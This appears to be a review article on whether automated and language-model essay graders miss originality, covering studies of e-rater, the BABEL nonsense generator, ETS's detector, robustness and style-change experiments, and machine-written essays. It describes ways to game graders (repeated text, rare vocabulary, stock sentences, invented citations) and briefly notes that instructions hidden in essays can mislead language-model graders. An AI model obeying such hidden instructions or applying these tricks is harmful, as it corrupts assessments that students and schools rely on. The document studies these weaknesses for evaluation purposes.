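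In this respect, people asked specifically to judge creativity had much the same weakness that critics attribute to machines. However, they were judging admissions essays, and varied wording can itself be creative. The result also depends on how well software measured the variety of ideas, which is harder to measure than the variety of words.

School markers may give voice even less credit. *Approaches and considerations for the assessment of writing* (Mroczkowski, 2026), a research review for Qualifications Scotland, summarizes a 2013 study by Humphrey and colleagues of 115 primary-school children in the United States. Each child had 30 minutes to write a personal narrative, which markers rated on a three-point scale for four aspects of voice, such as expressiveness and cultural voice, and for two mechanical qualities, conventions and clarity. The markers tended to associate academic ability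 with good grammar, spelling and punctuation, and gave little academic credit for creativity and individuality.

Humphrey and colleagues blamed standardized tests, which they thought pressed teachers to concentrate on conventions. This is plausible and fits the complaint by Ben-Simon and Bennett's writing experts that official rubrics left out style. But the markers were scoring children's stories for a study, not an exam, and teachers might value correct grammar in young children's work without any pressure from tests. Mroczkowski also cites a study of a writing scale based on expectations in England and Wales, in which markers were less consistent in scoring the development of ideas than in scoring vocabulary, sentence structure or technical accuracy.

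Moon, Johnson and colleagues examined uncommon ideas more directly, using brief answers in which undergraduates advised a student whose roommate was stealing food from the pizzeria where they both worked. Trained raters had scored 1,017 of the answers for originality and quality. The researchers measured how far each answer departed from the clusters of ideas in GPT-5-mini's answers. On average, an answer one standard deviation further away scored 0.20 standard deviations higher for originality but only 0.02 higher for quality, which was indistinguishable from zero.

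The raters therefore noticed uncommon ideas when asked about originality, but neither rewarded nor penalized them when asked about quality. A scorer trained on the quality ratings would have had no basis for scoring uncommon ideas differently from common ones. However, these answers averaged only 54 words, and "uncommon" meant rare in one model's output, not necessarily among students.

None of these studies had examiners mark pairs of equally good essays, one conventional and one unconventional, so they do not show how many marks, if any, a candidate loses by departing from convention. Their results still make it unsafe to assume that human graders would treat an unconventional essay well without the machine.

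### Language models as judges of stories and poems

Language models that are prompted to grade, rather than trained on human marks, often judge creativity differently from people. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a language model's judgments with human ratings of stories written by people. The Kendall correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of any quality, 0.23 for creativity, and 0.01 for surprise. Ignoring ties, the model and the people put about 62% of pairs of stories in the same order for creativity, and about half for surprise, which is no better than chance.

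Inconsistent human ratings would lower all of these figures, so they might partly explain the result for creativity. The contrast between elaboration and surprise is more informative. The model could partly recognize how detailed a story was, but its ratings for surprise had almost no relation to what surprised human readers. A model could have the same difficulty with an unexpected turn in an essay, although essays usually depend less on plot.

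Language models did better with poems. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) found that they sorted poems by quality more accurately than non-experts did, and that their judgments were consistent from one run to the next. Kaufman and colleagues' findings suggest that non-experts are a low standard. Still, many essay graders are not experts in creative writing, so a language model could disagree with a professional writer and still judge as well as the person who would otherwise have graded the essay.

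### What a trained grader could learn from these marks

A scorer trained on totals like those in the Korean study would have reliable evidence about spelling, register and structure, but very little about creativity. Adding creativity to the rubric does not solve this if readers cannot apply the criterion consistently. With marks from three such readers, a system would need many more essays to learn what they found creative than what they counted as a spelling error.

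On the ASAP essays, the overall mark accounts for 69% of the variation in the voice marks (a correlation of 0.83, squared), which leaves 31%. If the voice marks combine two readers who agreed about as well as the readers did on the overall mark for task 8, the combined marks would have a reliability of 0.76, and reader error would make up 24% of the variation. Only about 7% would be left for voice as something separate from general quality. A system trained to minimize prediction error would gain little by learning to score voice separately, even if it could.

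A model can learn more from the ratings of a panel of experts, because averaging them removes much of the noise. But it will also learn any habit the experts share, such as a preference for varied vocabulary. To Vima reports that the model trained on the admissions essay ratings learned such a habit.

Averaging also hides which essays divide readers, since marks of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three 3s. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) similarly argues that majority votes on creativity can erase systematic and meaningful disagreements.

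Gaudeau proposes training scorers on each reader's marks separately and using the spread of the predictions as a measure of confidence. With three predictions on a scale of 1 to 5, the measure is

$$C = 1-\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2_{\max}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the predictions and $\sigma^2_{\max}$, about 3.6, is the largest variance possible. Predictions of 3, 3 and 3 give a confidence of 1, and predictions of 1, 3 and 5 give 0.25. A divided prediction would not reveal whether an essay was brilliant or merely confusing, but a school could use it to decide which essays need another human reader.

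## Attempts to fool the graders

Human creativity marks are so noisy that it is hard to tell from them what a machine has missed. Essays written to fool a grader avoid much of this problem because their proper mark is fairly clear in advance. If a grader gives nonsense a 6, for example, readers can see the mark is wrong without consulting a panel of experts.

Attempts to fool automated graders can reveal that a grader rewards empty text or that it misses the merit of unusual text, and a grader can have either fault without the other. A program that gave every essay the top score would reward nonsense, but it would never mark a good essay too low. A program that gave high marks only to close paraphrases of a model answer would be hard to fool with nonsense, but it would fail nearly every original essay. Most attempts to fool graders have tested whether they reward empty text, whereas the complaint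 about originality is that graders miss the merit of unusual text.

### Tricking e-rater in both directions

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to write essays that the first version of e-rater, a feature-based scorer, would mark wrongly. Each writer received two of four tasks from the GRE, the American test for applicants to graduate school, and a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it detected. Writers were asked to produce two essays on each task, one that e-rater would mark too high and one that it would mark too low.

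Twenty-seven people, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's specialists in writing assessment, wrote 63 essays. Two trained readers marked each essay from 1 to 6 without knowing which way its writer hoped to mislead the program. The researchers then compared e-rater's mark with the readers' average.

| Writer's prediction | Essays | E-rater erred as predicted | Erred as predicted by two points or more |
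|---|---|---|---|
| Mark too high | 30 | 26 (87%) | 8 |
| Mark too low | 24 | 10 (42%) | 3 |

(The writers made no prediction for the other nine essays.)

The readers' marks correlated at 0.82 with each other, but e-rater's correlated at only 0.42 with one reader's and 0.37 with the other's. Repetition worked best. Some writers pasted in the same paragraphs several times, and others repeated a paragraph but replaced its first sentence, changed a few words and reordered the remaining sentences. An article in the teachers' magazine Tes mentions a paragraph repeated 37 times. Rambling or illogical essays also scored too high if they had complex sentences and words relevant to the topic.

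The essays that e-rater marked too low are closer to what critics worry about. The National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), which opposes machine scoring, wrote in its 2013 position statement, *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, that these essays had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. Both could plausibly cause trouble for a program that looks for cue words. A writer can move from one idea to the next without writing "however" or "in conclusion", and an allusion to *King Lear* brings in words that other essays on the task are unlikely to contain.

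Ten successes in 24 attempts is weak evidence of bias, though, because a scorer with no bias against these essays would fall below the readers' average a little less than half the time by chance. Chance is less likely to explain the three shortfalls of two points. In ETS's *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, a study from the same period, e-rater and human readers differed by more than one point, in either direction, on only 7% of ordinary essays. At that rate, 24 essays should include about one shortfall that large.

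The same ETS study found that e-rater gave fewer very high and very low marks than people did, so an excellent conventional essay could also have lost a point or two. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed conventional essays that the readers rated just as highly. Writing an essay that e-rater will underrate is also harder than pasting in a paragraph several times, so some of the 14 failures may be due to the writers.

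ETS's research staff wrote that critics were right that "clever nonsense" could fool systems such as e-rater, and that human readers should guard against this and against low marks for brilliant but nonconformist writing. Under the procedure ETS researchers recommended for the GRE in 2012, a human's mark stood if e-rater's was within half a point of it. Otherwise, a second person read the essay, and the two human marks were averaged.

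This protects a brilliant, unconventional essay if the first reader recognizes its quality. If that reader also marks it too low, e-rater's low mark will seem to confirm the judgment, and no second person will read it.

### BABEL, a generator of grammatical nonsense

Defenders of automated scoring used to say that expert writers could fool the machines but students could not. *BABEL Generator* describes how Perelman tested this claim with a computer program, which he considered less intelligent than any student. In 2014, he and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. They met once a week and had it working within four weeks.

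A user gives BABEL one to three keywords, and it writes an essay of about 500 words. Its developers have not described the technology in detail, but Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, report that BABEL uses the Dada Engine. This software generates text from a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences, and chooses at random wherever the rules allow more than one option.

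One published example, an essay on snow and holidays, includes the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" Another includes "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" In both, the next sentence begins "The reply to this query is that". Most of the sentences in these essays are nearly grammatical and full of long, rare words, but they make no sense.

Perelman (2020) reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that BABEL's essays got high scores from all four systems the team could access: e-rater, LightSide, a classroom version of IntelliMetric, and EASE, an open-source scorer developed for the online course provider edX. All four used the older, feature-based approach. Pearson refused to let Perelman test its Intelligent Essay Assessor.

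The fullest results are for e-rater. Perelman paid to use ScoreItNow, a practice website for the GRE, and published the marks and lengths of 38 essays. To make the longer ones, Perelman generated two essays from the same keywords and mixed their paragraphs at random. Grouped by length, the marks were as follows:

| Length in words | Essays | Marked 4 | Marked 5 | Marked 6 | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
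| Under 600 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 600–899 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 900–998 | 26 | 0 | 11 | 15 | 5.6 |

All 38 essays were nonsense, yet none scored below a 4, and the longer ones scored over a point higher on average than the shorter ones. Another essay, of 1,071 words, got a 0 because it exceeded the program's length limit. The website's comments on essays with top marks included praise for "a clear and insightful position on the issue".

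BABEL shows that an essay did not need a single intelligible idea to get e-rater's highest mark, a 6. It does not show that an original essay would lose marks. An original essay that was long, used a varied vocabulary and had few errors might also have received a 6, for the same reasons the nonsense essay did.

### A detector for BABEL essays

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, two of them at ETS, responded by building a detector. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 essay tasks of five types and scored them with e-rater. The 2014 version gave most of them a 4 or 5, and none triggered its existing warning flags. A 2016 version, which had new features for grammar and coherence, gave many essays a 3 on three of the task types, but its scores hardly changed on the other two.

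For comparison, the researchers selected essays that real candidates had written in good faith, with a similar distribution of e-rater scores. They then trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, to tell the two groups apart using e-rater's own features. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays it had not been trained on.

The e-rater features that had earned the BABEL essays high marks could also easily expose them when used in a decision tree. E-rater adds its features up, so if rarer words raise the mark, still rarer words raise it further. A decision tree can instead apply a cutoff and treat vocabulary beyond a certain level of rarity as a sign of nonsense. The BABEL essays' values for vocabulary sophistication barely overlapped with those of the real essays, if at all, so one cutoff would have separated almost all of them. Their values for mechanics,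 such as punctuation, overlapped a great deal.

Cahill and colleagues also ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real examinations to see whether it would flag honest work. It flagged 90 by their count for each task, though their abstract gives the total as 76. Human readers had rejected 58 of the 90 as unscorable, given 31 a mark of 1, and given one a mark of 2, so the detector flagged no real essay that they had marked 3 or higher. In important examinations, a flagged essay goes to another human reader.

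The researchers also tried a more general test of whether an essay is coherent. They represented its words as vectors and averaged the cosine between every pair of content words. BABEL essays had lower averages than real ones on all five kinds of task, though with considerable overlap on one. This measure could detect nonsense that does not rely on rare words. It might also lower the marks of a student who connects two distant subjects in an original way, so it would need testing on good unconventional essays before being used for scoring.

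Perelman's 2020 article calls the detector a solution to a problem that does not exist, because no student can run BABEL during an examination. Its purpose was to expose a weakness in the scoring, and Perelman argues that the weakness remained. The article did not retest e-rater but drew on the ETS team's own results, including the fact that the 2016 version still gave almost all the BABEL essays a 5 on one of the two tasks for learners of English. (ETS has continued to develop the detector and received a patent on it in December 2023.)

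Perelman is right that the detector recognizes BABEL's style rather than a lack of meaning. Cahill and colleagues largely agree. They call BABEL an extreme example and expect essays that mix some nonsense with reasonable text to be harder to identify.

Extreme examples do not show how much a real student could gain. In a 2014 ETS study by Bejar and colleagues, a program replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, as a student with a memorized list might. E-rater's mark stayed the same for 80 to 90% of the essays. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. A student could memorize more than that, but would also have to fit the words into sentences and avoid alarming a human reader.

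There is some evidence from real students. On the GRE's opinion task, e-rater scored candidates from mainland China 0.60 standard deviations higher than human readers did. ETS researchers suggested that this might be because coaching schools have students memorize long passages, which human readers may recognize as slightly off topic. Another possible cause, according to Perelman, is that e-rater misses many errors in the use of articles. In a report from The Verge, excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Students Figured Out AI Was Grading Their Work*, a student who had tried to keep answers semi-coherent said that a random string of relevant words would have earned 100%.

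### Altered essays and neural scorers

Researchers have tested neural scorers by altering essays that already have marks and scoring them again.

Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, did this with the ASAP essays. They tested four neural scorers and EASE, one of the systems that BABEL had fooled. The neural scorers included Taghipour and Ng's network and one designed to follow an essay's coherence. They inserted song lyrics, political speeches, false statements or Wikipedia sentences on unrelated subjects. They also repeated sentences, deleted them, damaged their grammar or swapped words for synonyms. The changes amounted to 10 to 25% of an essay's length, at its beginning, middle or end.

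The automated scorers' marks generally changed little. On a scale converted to run from 1 to 10, they rose by about a point for some alterations and fell by no more than two points for others. Unrelated text raised marks on average. Two hundred human raters marked down every kind of altered essay, typically by three or four points. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the raters knew the original essay's mark, which encouraged them to look for damage. A marker who found four lines of a pop song in an ordinary pile of essays might take off less.

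Kabra and colleagues call this lack of reaction "overstability". The averaging step in Taghipour and Ng's network helps explain it. Adding 100 words of fluent but irrelevant text to a 400-word essay changes only a fifth of what is averaged directly. The added text can also alter the network's summaries of the words that follow, but nothing in the design gives an absurd passage extra weight.

Developers can train a scorer to resist particular tricks. *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019) describes a BERT-based system trained to detect essays with shuffled sentences and essays written for a different task. The paper reports that the system gave both kinds very low marks, although shuffled essays were much harder to detect than off-topic ones. Kabra and colleagues tested this system and four others and concluded that none withstood their alterations, so training against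 two tricks evidently did not protect it from others.

Overstability may also make a scorer insensitive to originality. If replacing or adding a fifth of an essay's content barely changes its mark, replacing a stale argument with a fresh one may barely change it either. Such a scorer would give students no reason to risk an original argument, but it would not penalize them for making one, as a scorer biased against originality would. To detect that bias, the researchers would have had to improve the essays instead of damaging them.

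A scorer that guards against shuffled essays by treating unexpected sentence order as a defect might also mark down a story that opens with its ending. The 2019 system gave shuffled essays low marks, but that does not show whether it could tell a deliberate rearrangement from a random one.

### Tricks that work less well on language models

Repeating text has long been one of the most dependable tricks. In a study by Ravindran and Choi, duplicating a whole answer changed the mark by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. The scorer was a transformer, the same type of neural network as BERT. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tried the same trick on a system that uses GPT-5 models, and it lowered scores.

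Walsh and Ivan's hybrid system scores short answers to questions about workplace and student dilemmas, such as how two friends could have run a group project better. Language models classify whether an answer shows certain qualities, and a regression formula trained on human ratings turns those classifications into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan added text to 545 answers and had the system score them again.

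| Text added | Average length (words) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| A second copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the situation | 96 | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 |

Padding did not raise scores, even when it made answers 77% longer. Adding a stock sentence raised them slightly, and a coached student could memorize such a sentence. The system heavily penalized answers to the wrong question. Randomly changing as many as 30% of the letters made little difference, which was appropriate because the test was not supposed to measure spelling.

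These results are encouraging, but Walsh and Ivan work for Acuity Insights, the company that developed the system. They designed it to ignore writing quality, but an essay grader has to consider style, so style can distort its scores. The answers were also much shorter than most essays.

Other results suggest that simple tricks tend to fail on language models, while changes of style may succeed. Papernotes' *Gaming the Answer Matcher* summarizes a 2026 study of models that compare a student's answer with a correct one. Adding words, offering several answers at once, or following the right answer with a contradictory one did not raise scores and often lowered them. By contrast, an informal test on the blog Wondering About AI found that sophisticated vocabulary and invented citations raised the marks models gave essays. The blog is a weak source, but the effect of invented citations is worth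 testing properly, because a grader that cannot look up a source has little way of detecting that it is false.

Corsi and colleagues' study of British psychology assignments supports the same conclusion. According to a University of Cambridge report on the research, the models also gave higher marks to work with more words that signal connections between ideas. This is a correlation, and good arguments need such words, but students can also insert them mechanically. Perelman quotes a 1983 account of placement essays at Brooklyn College in which a whole batch of students had used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The human readers noticed the repetition because they had read the whole batch, but a model that receives one essay at a time could not detect it.

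A program can also search for wording that a model prefers. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) examined AI reviews of scientific papers, a task similar to essay grading. Superficially rewording a paper's abstract substantially improved the reviews it received, even though the scientific content stayed the same and the rewriting didn't require knowing which model would review the paper. Essay graders may not be equally vulnerable, but students have access to the same rewriting tools.

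A student may be able to get full marks from a machine grader without any trick, by submitting an essay written by a language model. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, a study of Estonian exams, had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, write 20 essays. A GPT grader gave 19 of them the maximum of 27 points and the other one 26, while it gave the students' essays an average of 18.2. Across 764 student essays, one human grader gave full marks seven times and the other twice. The model's essays may have been good enough to deserve their marks, but when 19 of 20 get the maximum, the scores cannot distinguish any exceptional essays from the merely fluent ones.

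Instructions hidden in an essay can also mislead some language model graders. *Prompting Science Report 5* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found that the risk depends on the model and the wording.

### What would test No More Marking's judges

No More Marking is more confident about its own system, in which language models compare pairs of essays. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, April 2026) discusses a year of using these AI judges. Daisy Christodoulou, the company's director of education, reported that she had tried to think like a hacker and found no systematic way to get an undeserved top mark.

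No More Marking had reached a much less favorable conclusion in January 2025, when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 48 stories by ten-year-olds. Reversing the order of the two stories in each pair changed 23% of the model's 398 decisions, and the company described language models as easily misled. The models and the company's methods have changed since then, so the earlier result does not refute the later statement. But a company that checked only how often the model agreed with teachers might have missed this fault.

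In an interview summarized in Eedi's *AI in Education #1*, Christodoulou said that a model with 80% agreement that did not mark on length would be better than one with 95% that did, because the second would get worse as soon as people discovered that it rewarded length. After each assessment, Christodoulou's company reviews the best and worst essays and the largest disagreements between teachers and AI. Teachers make about a tenth of the decisions, enough for every piece of writing to receive two human decisions.

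These checks would probably catch a crude trick. An essay made of one repeated paragraph would lose to ordinary essays whenever a teacher compared them, and the gap between the human and AI judgments would be obvious. A trick that gained a pupil 10 or 15 points on the company's scale would be much harder to spot. Many of the disagreements between teachers and the AI already involve pieces with scores that close, so a small unfair gain would look like ordinary disagreement. The checks would also miss an essay that fooled both the teachers and the AI.

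A direct test would start with essays whose positions on the scale are already well established. Researchers could make several altered copies of each, with repeated passages, memorized openings, rarer vocabulary, invented evidence or extra connecting words, and have the AI judges compare them with the same set of other essays as before. Any change in position would then be due to the alteration or to random variation, which researchers could measure by entering some essays twice unchanged. A program could also rewrite essays repeatedly and keep whichever version the AI judges preferred, while teachers checked that the content had not improved. This would search for weaknesses far more thoroughly than one person trying to think like a hacker.

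Christodoulou and Wheadon say they have ideas for similar adversarial tests, but acknowledge that AI still struggles with responses outside its training data. This admission matters more for originality than the claim about gaming, because a judge that nobody can trick with empty text might still undervalue an essay unlike those it was trained on.

Testing whether AI judges miss merit in unconventional essays would require a different set of essays. A large panel of experienced readers would have to choose unconventional essays they considered excellent and pair each with a conventional essay they rated equally highly. The readers would need to agree well on both essays in each pair. If the AI judges consistently placed the unconventional essays lower, they would be missing merit that people could see. The set should also include poor unconventional essays, to check that the judges were not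 simply rewarding or penalizing strangeness.

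## Experiments that change the style or the author of an essay

Some researchers have tested what graders reward by changing only the style of an essay, for instance by rewriting an argument in slang. Others have changed the author by submitting language models' essays, which are usually fluent and resemble one another. Both designs give better evidence of what causes a score than agreement figures do.

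### The same argument in slang

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Jadhav, Danve and Shaw tested whether language models mark down an informal style when the content stays the same. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and argumentative essay writing. They then rewrote every answer three ways: with grammar and spelling mistakes, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal solution to an equation ended "then just divide by 2 and boom x = 4".

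Two open models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, marked the originals and the 180 rewrites from 1 to 10. The instructions told them to judge only the content and not to take off marks for grammar, style or informal language. Both models marked down the rewritten essays anyway:

| Rewrite of the essay | Average penalty, Llama 3.3 | Average penalty, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
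| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

Slang lowered an essay's score more than mistakes did, and Llama's penalty for it was very uniform. The effect size that Jadhav and colleagues report implies that the 20 penalties had a standard deviation of only 0.45. Since the marks were whole numbers, at least 16 of the 20 essays must have lost exactly two points. In mathematics and programming, by contrast, only one of the 12 average penalties was statistically distinguishable from zero.

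Every grading request in Jadhav and colleagues' study included an instruction to ignore style, and the bias persisted. They conclude that telling a model to ignore style does not prevent the bias. But because no request omitted the instruction, there is no way to tell whether it removed most of a much larger penalty or had no effect.

Some of the penalty may also have been deserved. A casual version of an essay can easily lose a qualification or blur a reason, whereas anyone can check that an equation's solution is still right when it's written in slang. Jadhav and colleagues assigned the human marks themselves, one for each question, and no independent reader marked the rewrites. The instruction to judge whether the content was correct suits an equation better than an essay on a social issue. When there is no correct answer to check, a model may judge the style instead.

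The result matters for voice because many distinctive writers are informal. But these rewrites translated a finished essay into slang, whereas a good informal writer chooses where to be casual and why. A grader could give the rewrites low scores and still score good informal writing highly.

### Changing one feature of the language at a time

In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) altered real essays by learners of English and compared how the marks from trained scorers and prompted language models changed. GPT-4 Turbo produced versions of each essay with the errors corrected, with more elaborate language, and with simpler language. Ordinary software introduced mistakes or shuffled the sentences. The table shows the average change in mark, on a scale of 1 to 5, for 1,100 TOEFL essays. BERT was trained on marked essays, while the other two models were given none.

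| Change to the essay | BERT | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | +1.03 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| Words misspelled | −0.92 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| Words swapped within sentences | −1.26 | −0.80 | −0.41 |
| More elaborate language | +0.42 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
| Simpler language | −0.69 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Sentences shuffled within paragraphs | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Sentences shuffled across the whole essay | −0.01 | −0.29 | −0.19 |

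Shuffling all of an essay's sentences lowered the score BERT gave it by a hundredth of a point. Yet BERT agreed with human graders far more closely (kappa 0.74) than GPT-4 Turbo (0.38) or Llama (0.39) did. Shuffling probably had so little effect because real candidates hardly ever write their sentences in random order, so a scorer trained on their essays had few examples from which to learn that order matters.

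A scorer that gives a shuffled essay the same mark cannot be rewarding the standard sequence of introduction, body and conclusion. This weakens the charge that machines reward conventional structure, although the scorer might still reward stock phrases that usually accompany that sequence, such as "in conclusion", wherever they appear.

The language models lowered the scores of shuffled essays, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models follow the rubric more fully. But the deductions were small. GPT-4 Turbo took off nearly three times as much for misspelled words as for random order. Nobody marked the altered essays by hand, so the right deduction is unknown, but many teachers would surely take off more than 0.3 of a point for a shuffled essay.

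Llama's higher marks for elaborate language are more worrying for students who write plainly. In one example, rewriting turned a student's plan to open a store into a plan to "inaugurate my own boutique". Such changes raised Llama's marks more than correcting every error did. On a second collection of learners' essays, the gain was 1.63 points, or 1.08 when the instructions included some marked examples. Some gain is legitimate, because a wide vocabulary and varied sentences are among the criteria in language-test rubrics. The rewriting also changed the meaning somewhat, according to a comparison of the texts' vectors.

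### Unconventional essays of equal quality

None of the studies reviewed here directly tested whether automated graders penalize originality. That would require rewriting conventional essays into unconventional ones that readers consider equally good, and having machines grade both versions.

Wang and colleagues left content out of their experiment because a researcher can change an essay's language without changing its content, but not the reverse. An uncommon argument needs different words and may need more of them, so a lower mark could be due to the vocabulary or the length. Researchers could reduce this problem by having the same writers produce both versions at the same length, which would be expensive but feasible.

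Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had a language model rewrite each of 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American Electoral College in three ways. One prompt asked it only to improve the essay, another to strengthen the argument in specified ways, and a third to rewrite the essay "in your own way". GPT-5 then rated the structure of every version. The rewritten essays scored higher on measures of quality but were more alike in how their parts fitted together, and the variance on that measure fell by 70 to 78%. They varied more in the number of perspectives they considered, and those written under the specific instructions also varied more in depth of argument.

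A student could therefore get a better mark from such a grader with an essay that was more like everyone else's. The experiment does not show that the resemblance caused the better mark, because the rewriting also changed many other things. A model also did all the measuring, so a bias toward machine-edited prose could have inflated the measured gain in quality.

### Twenty essays by GPT-4.1

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (January 2026) has the most striking result for machine-written essays. Estonia plans to move its school examinations onto computers, and its examinations agency supplied the essays from a trial in spring 2024: 781 by ninth-graders and 764 by students in the twelfth and final grade, who had to write about 400 words. Two people marked each essay from 0 to 3 in nine categories, for a maximum of 27.

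The rubric leaves some room for individuality. Its criteria include a "captivating" title and "rich and unique" vocabulary, although wording too far from standard written Estonian lowers the mark. Human graders gave zeros to a few students who ignored the task, including some who wrote a poem. It is not known whether any of the poems were good.

The researchers compared each model's total with the average of the two human totals. They also checked how often the model's total fell within the human range, which ran from the sum of the lower human marks in each category to the sum of the higher ones.

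| Grade and model | Average difference from human marks | Average error | Within human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th, GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| 9th, o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| 9th, GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| 9th, Gemini 2 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| 9th, Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| 12th, Gemini 2 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| 12th, GPT-4.1, stricter instructions | +4.27 | 4.69 | 39% |
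| 12th, GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |

The paper describes this performance as comparable to human raters'. That is reasonable for most of the models on the ninth-grade essays, but generous for GPT-4.1 on the twelfth-grade essays, where most of its totals fell outside the human range. The human marks were not very consistent either. In the real 2024 twelfth-grade examination, 8.5% of essays needed a third marker because the first two disagreed so much, and 60% of the 96 appeals raised the mark.

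For the five language categories, the researchers also trained formulas on counts of errors, word lengths and similar features. These did about as well as the language models or better, especially on punctuation and spelling. The formulas could give fractional marks, which made it easier to come close to an average of two human marks.

GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays on one of the twelfth-grade tasks and graded them itself under the stricter instructions. It gave 19 of them full marks and took one point off the other for spelling. Human graders had given the students' essays an average of 13.95.

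The 13-point gap between that average and the machine-written essays' 26.95 exaggerates the difference, because the marks come from different graders. GPT-4.1 gave the students an average of 18.2, so by its marking the machine-written essays were ahead by about 8.8 points. Their lead might have been larger on a scale with a higher maximum, since nearly all of them received the maximum mark.

The paper reports no human marks for the 20 essays. GPT-4.1 also had an advantage as a writer because the researchers turned the grading rubric into advice and included it in the writing instructions. The students wrote under time pressure, and some did not take a trial examination seriously. The paper warns against treating the result as a contest between machines and students, and suggests that it shows how easily a model can produce the qualities listed in a rubric.

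### Machine-written essays with human marks

In an ETS study, Zhong and colleagues had ten language models write 200 essays each for two GRE tasks. Trained GRE raters marked all 2,000 from 0 to 6 without knowing that machines had written them, and e-rater marked them too. The human marks show which of e-rater's marks were too high.

| Model that wrote the essays | Human raters | E-rater | Difference |
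|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | +0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | +0.79 |
| Llama 13B (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | +2.22 |

E-rater's average score was higher than the human average for all ten models. Human raters gave 6.5% of GPT-4o's essays a 6, while e-rater gave 31.5% of them a 6 and none below a 5. The largest difference was for the original Llama model, which wrote the worst essays. Human raters gave most of them a 1, 2 or 3.

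E-rater's features explain much of this. GPT-4o's essays had fewer punctuation and usage mistakes, longer words and more elements such as main points than 200 essays that people wrote for the GRE in 2021. Hao, who worked on the study, explained in June 2026 that ETS had trained e-rater on people's essays, in which careful language usually accompanies better reasoning. A language model can write faultless sentences with little reasoning behind them, so e-rater scores its essays too high when it gives those features the same weight.

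Hao argues that this does not make e-rater flawed, because AI has changed the conditions e-rater was built for. ETS can keep language models out of a supervised examination, and Hao expects the problem mainly in unsupervised assignments, where scoring systems would first have to screen out machine-written essays if the rules forbid them. But even among human writers, polish and thought never matched perfectly, so a student with a good argument but clumsy sentences loses marks under the same weights.

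*The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (Susanto, Woo and colleagues, 2026) examined compositions by 90 secondary students in Hong Kong who were learning English and could use language models. Human experts tended to give lower marks to compositions written with more help from a model. Weaker students may have asked for more help, so this does not show that the help made the writing worse.

### Trained scorers that disagree about machine text

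Different kinds of trained scorer can react to machine-written essays in opposite ways. In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023) trained seven scorers on essays by people, then used them to mark 3,023 essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They adjusted the comparison for length because the GPT essays tended to be longer.

BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, gave the GPT-3.5 essays higher scores than the human ones, about 15% higher in BERT's case (0.78 compared with 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1). Two feature-based scorers gave the human essays scores about 10 to 15% higher, and two older kinds of neural network scored them 26 to 32% higher. But when the task was to respond to a source text, which leaves the least room for originality, all the scorers gave GPT's essays higher scores than the human ones.

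Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest that BERT and RoBERTa may favor GPT's writing because they were trained on some of the same text, such as Wikipedia. Their analysis offers limited support for this explanation. BERT gave some weight to words that appeared only in the GPT essays, such as authors' names, but it generally gave telltale words more weight in human essays. BERT and RoBERTa were also the most accurate of the seven scorers on human essays, so they may simply have been better at recognizing good writing. Nobody marked the GPT essays by hand, so it is unclear which scorers were right.

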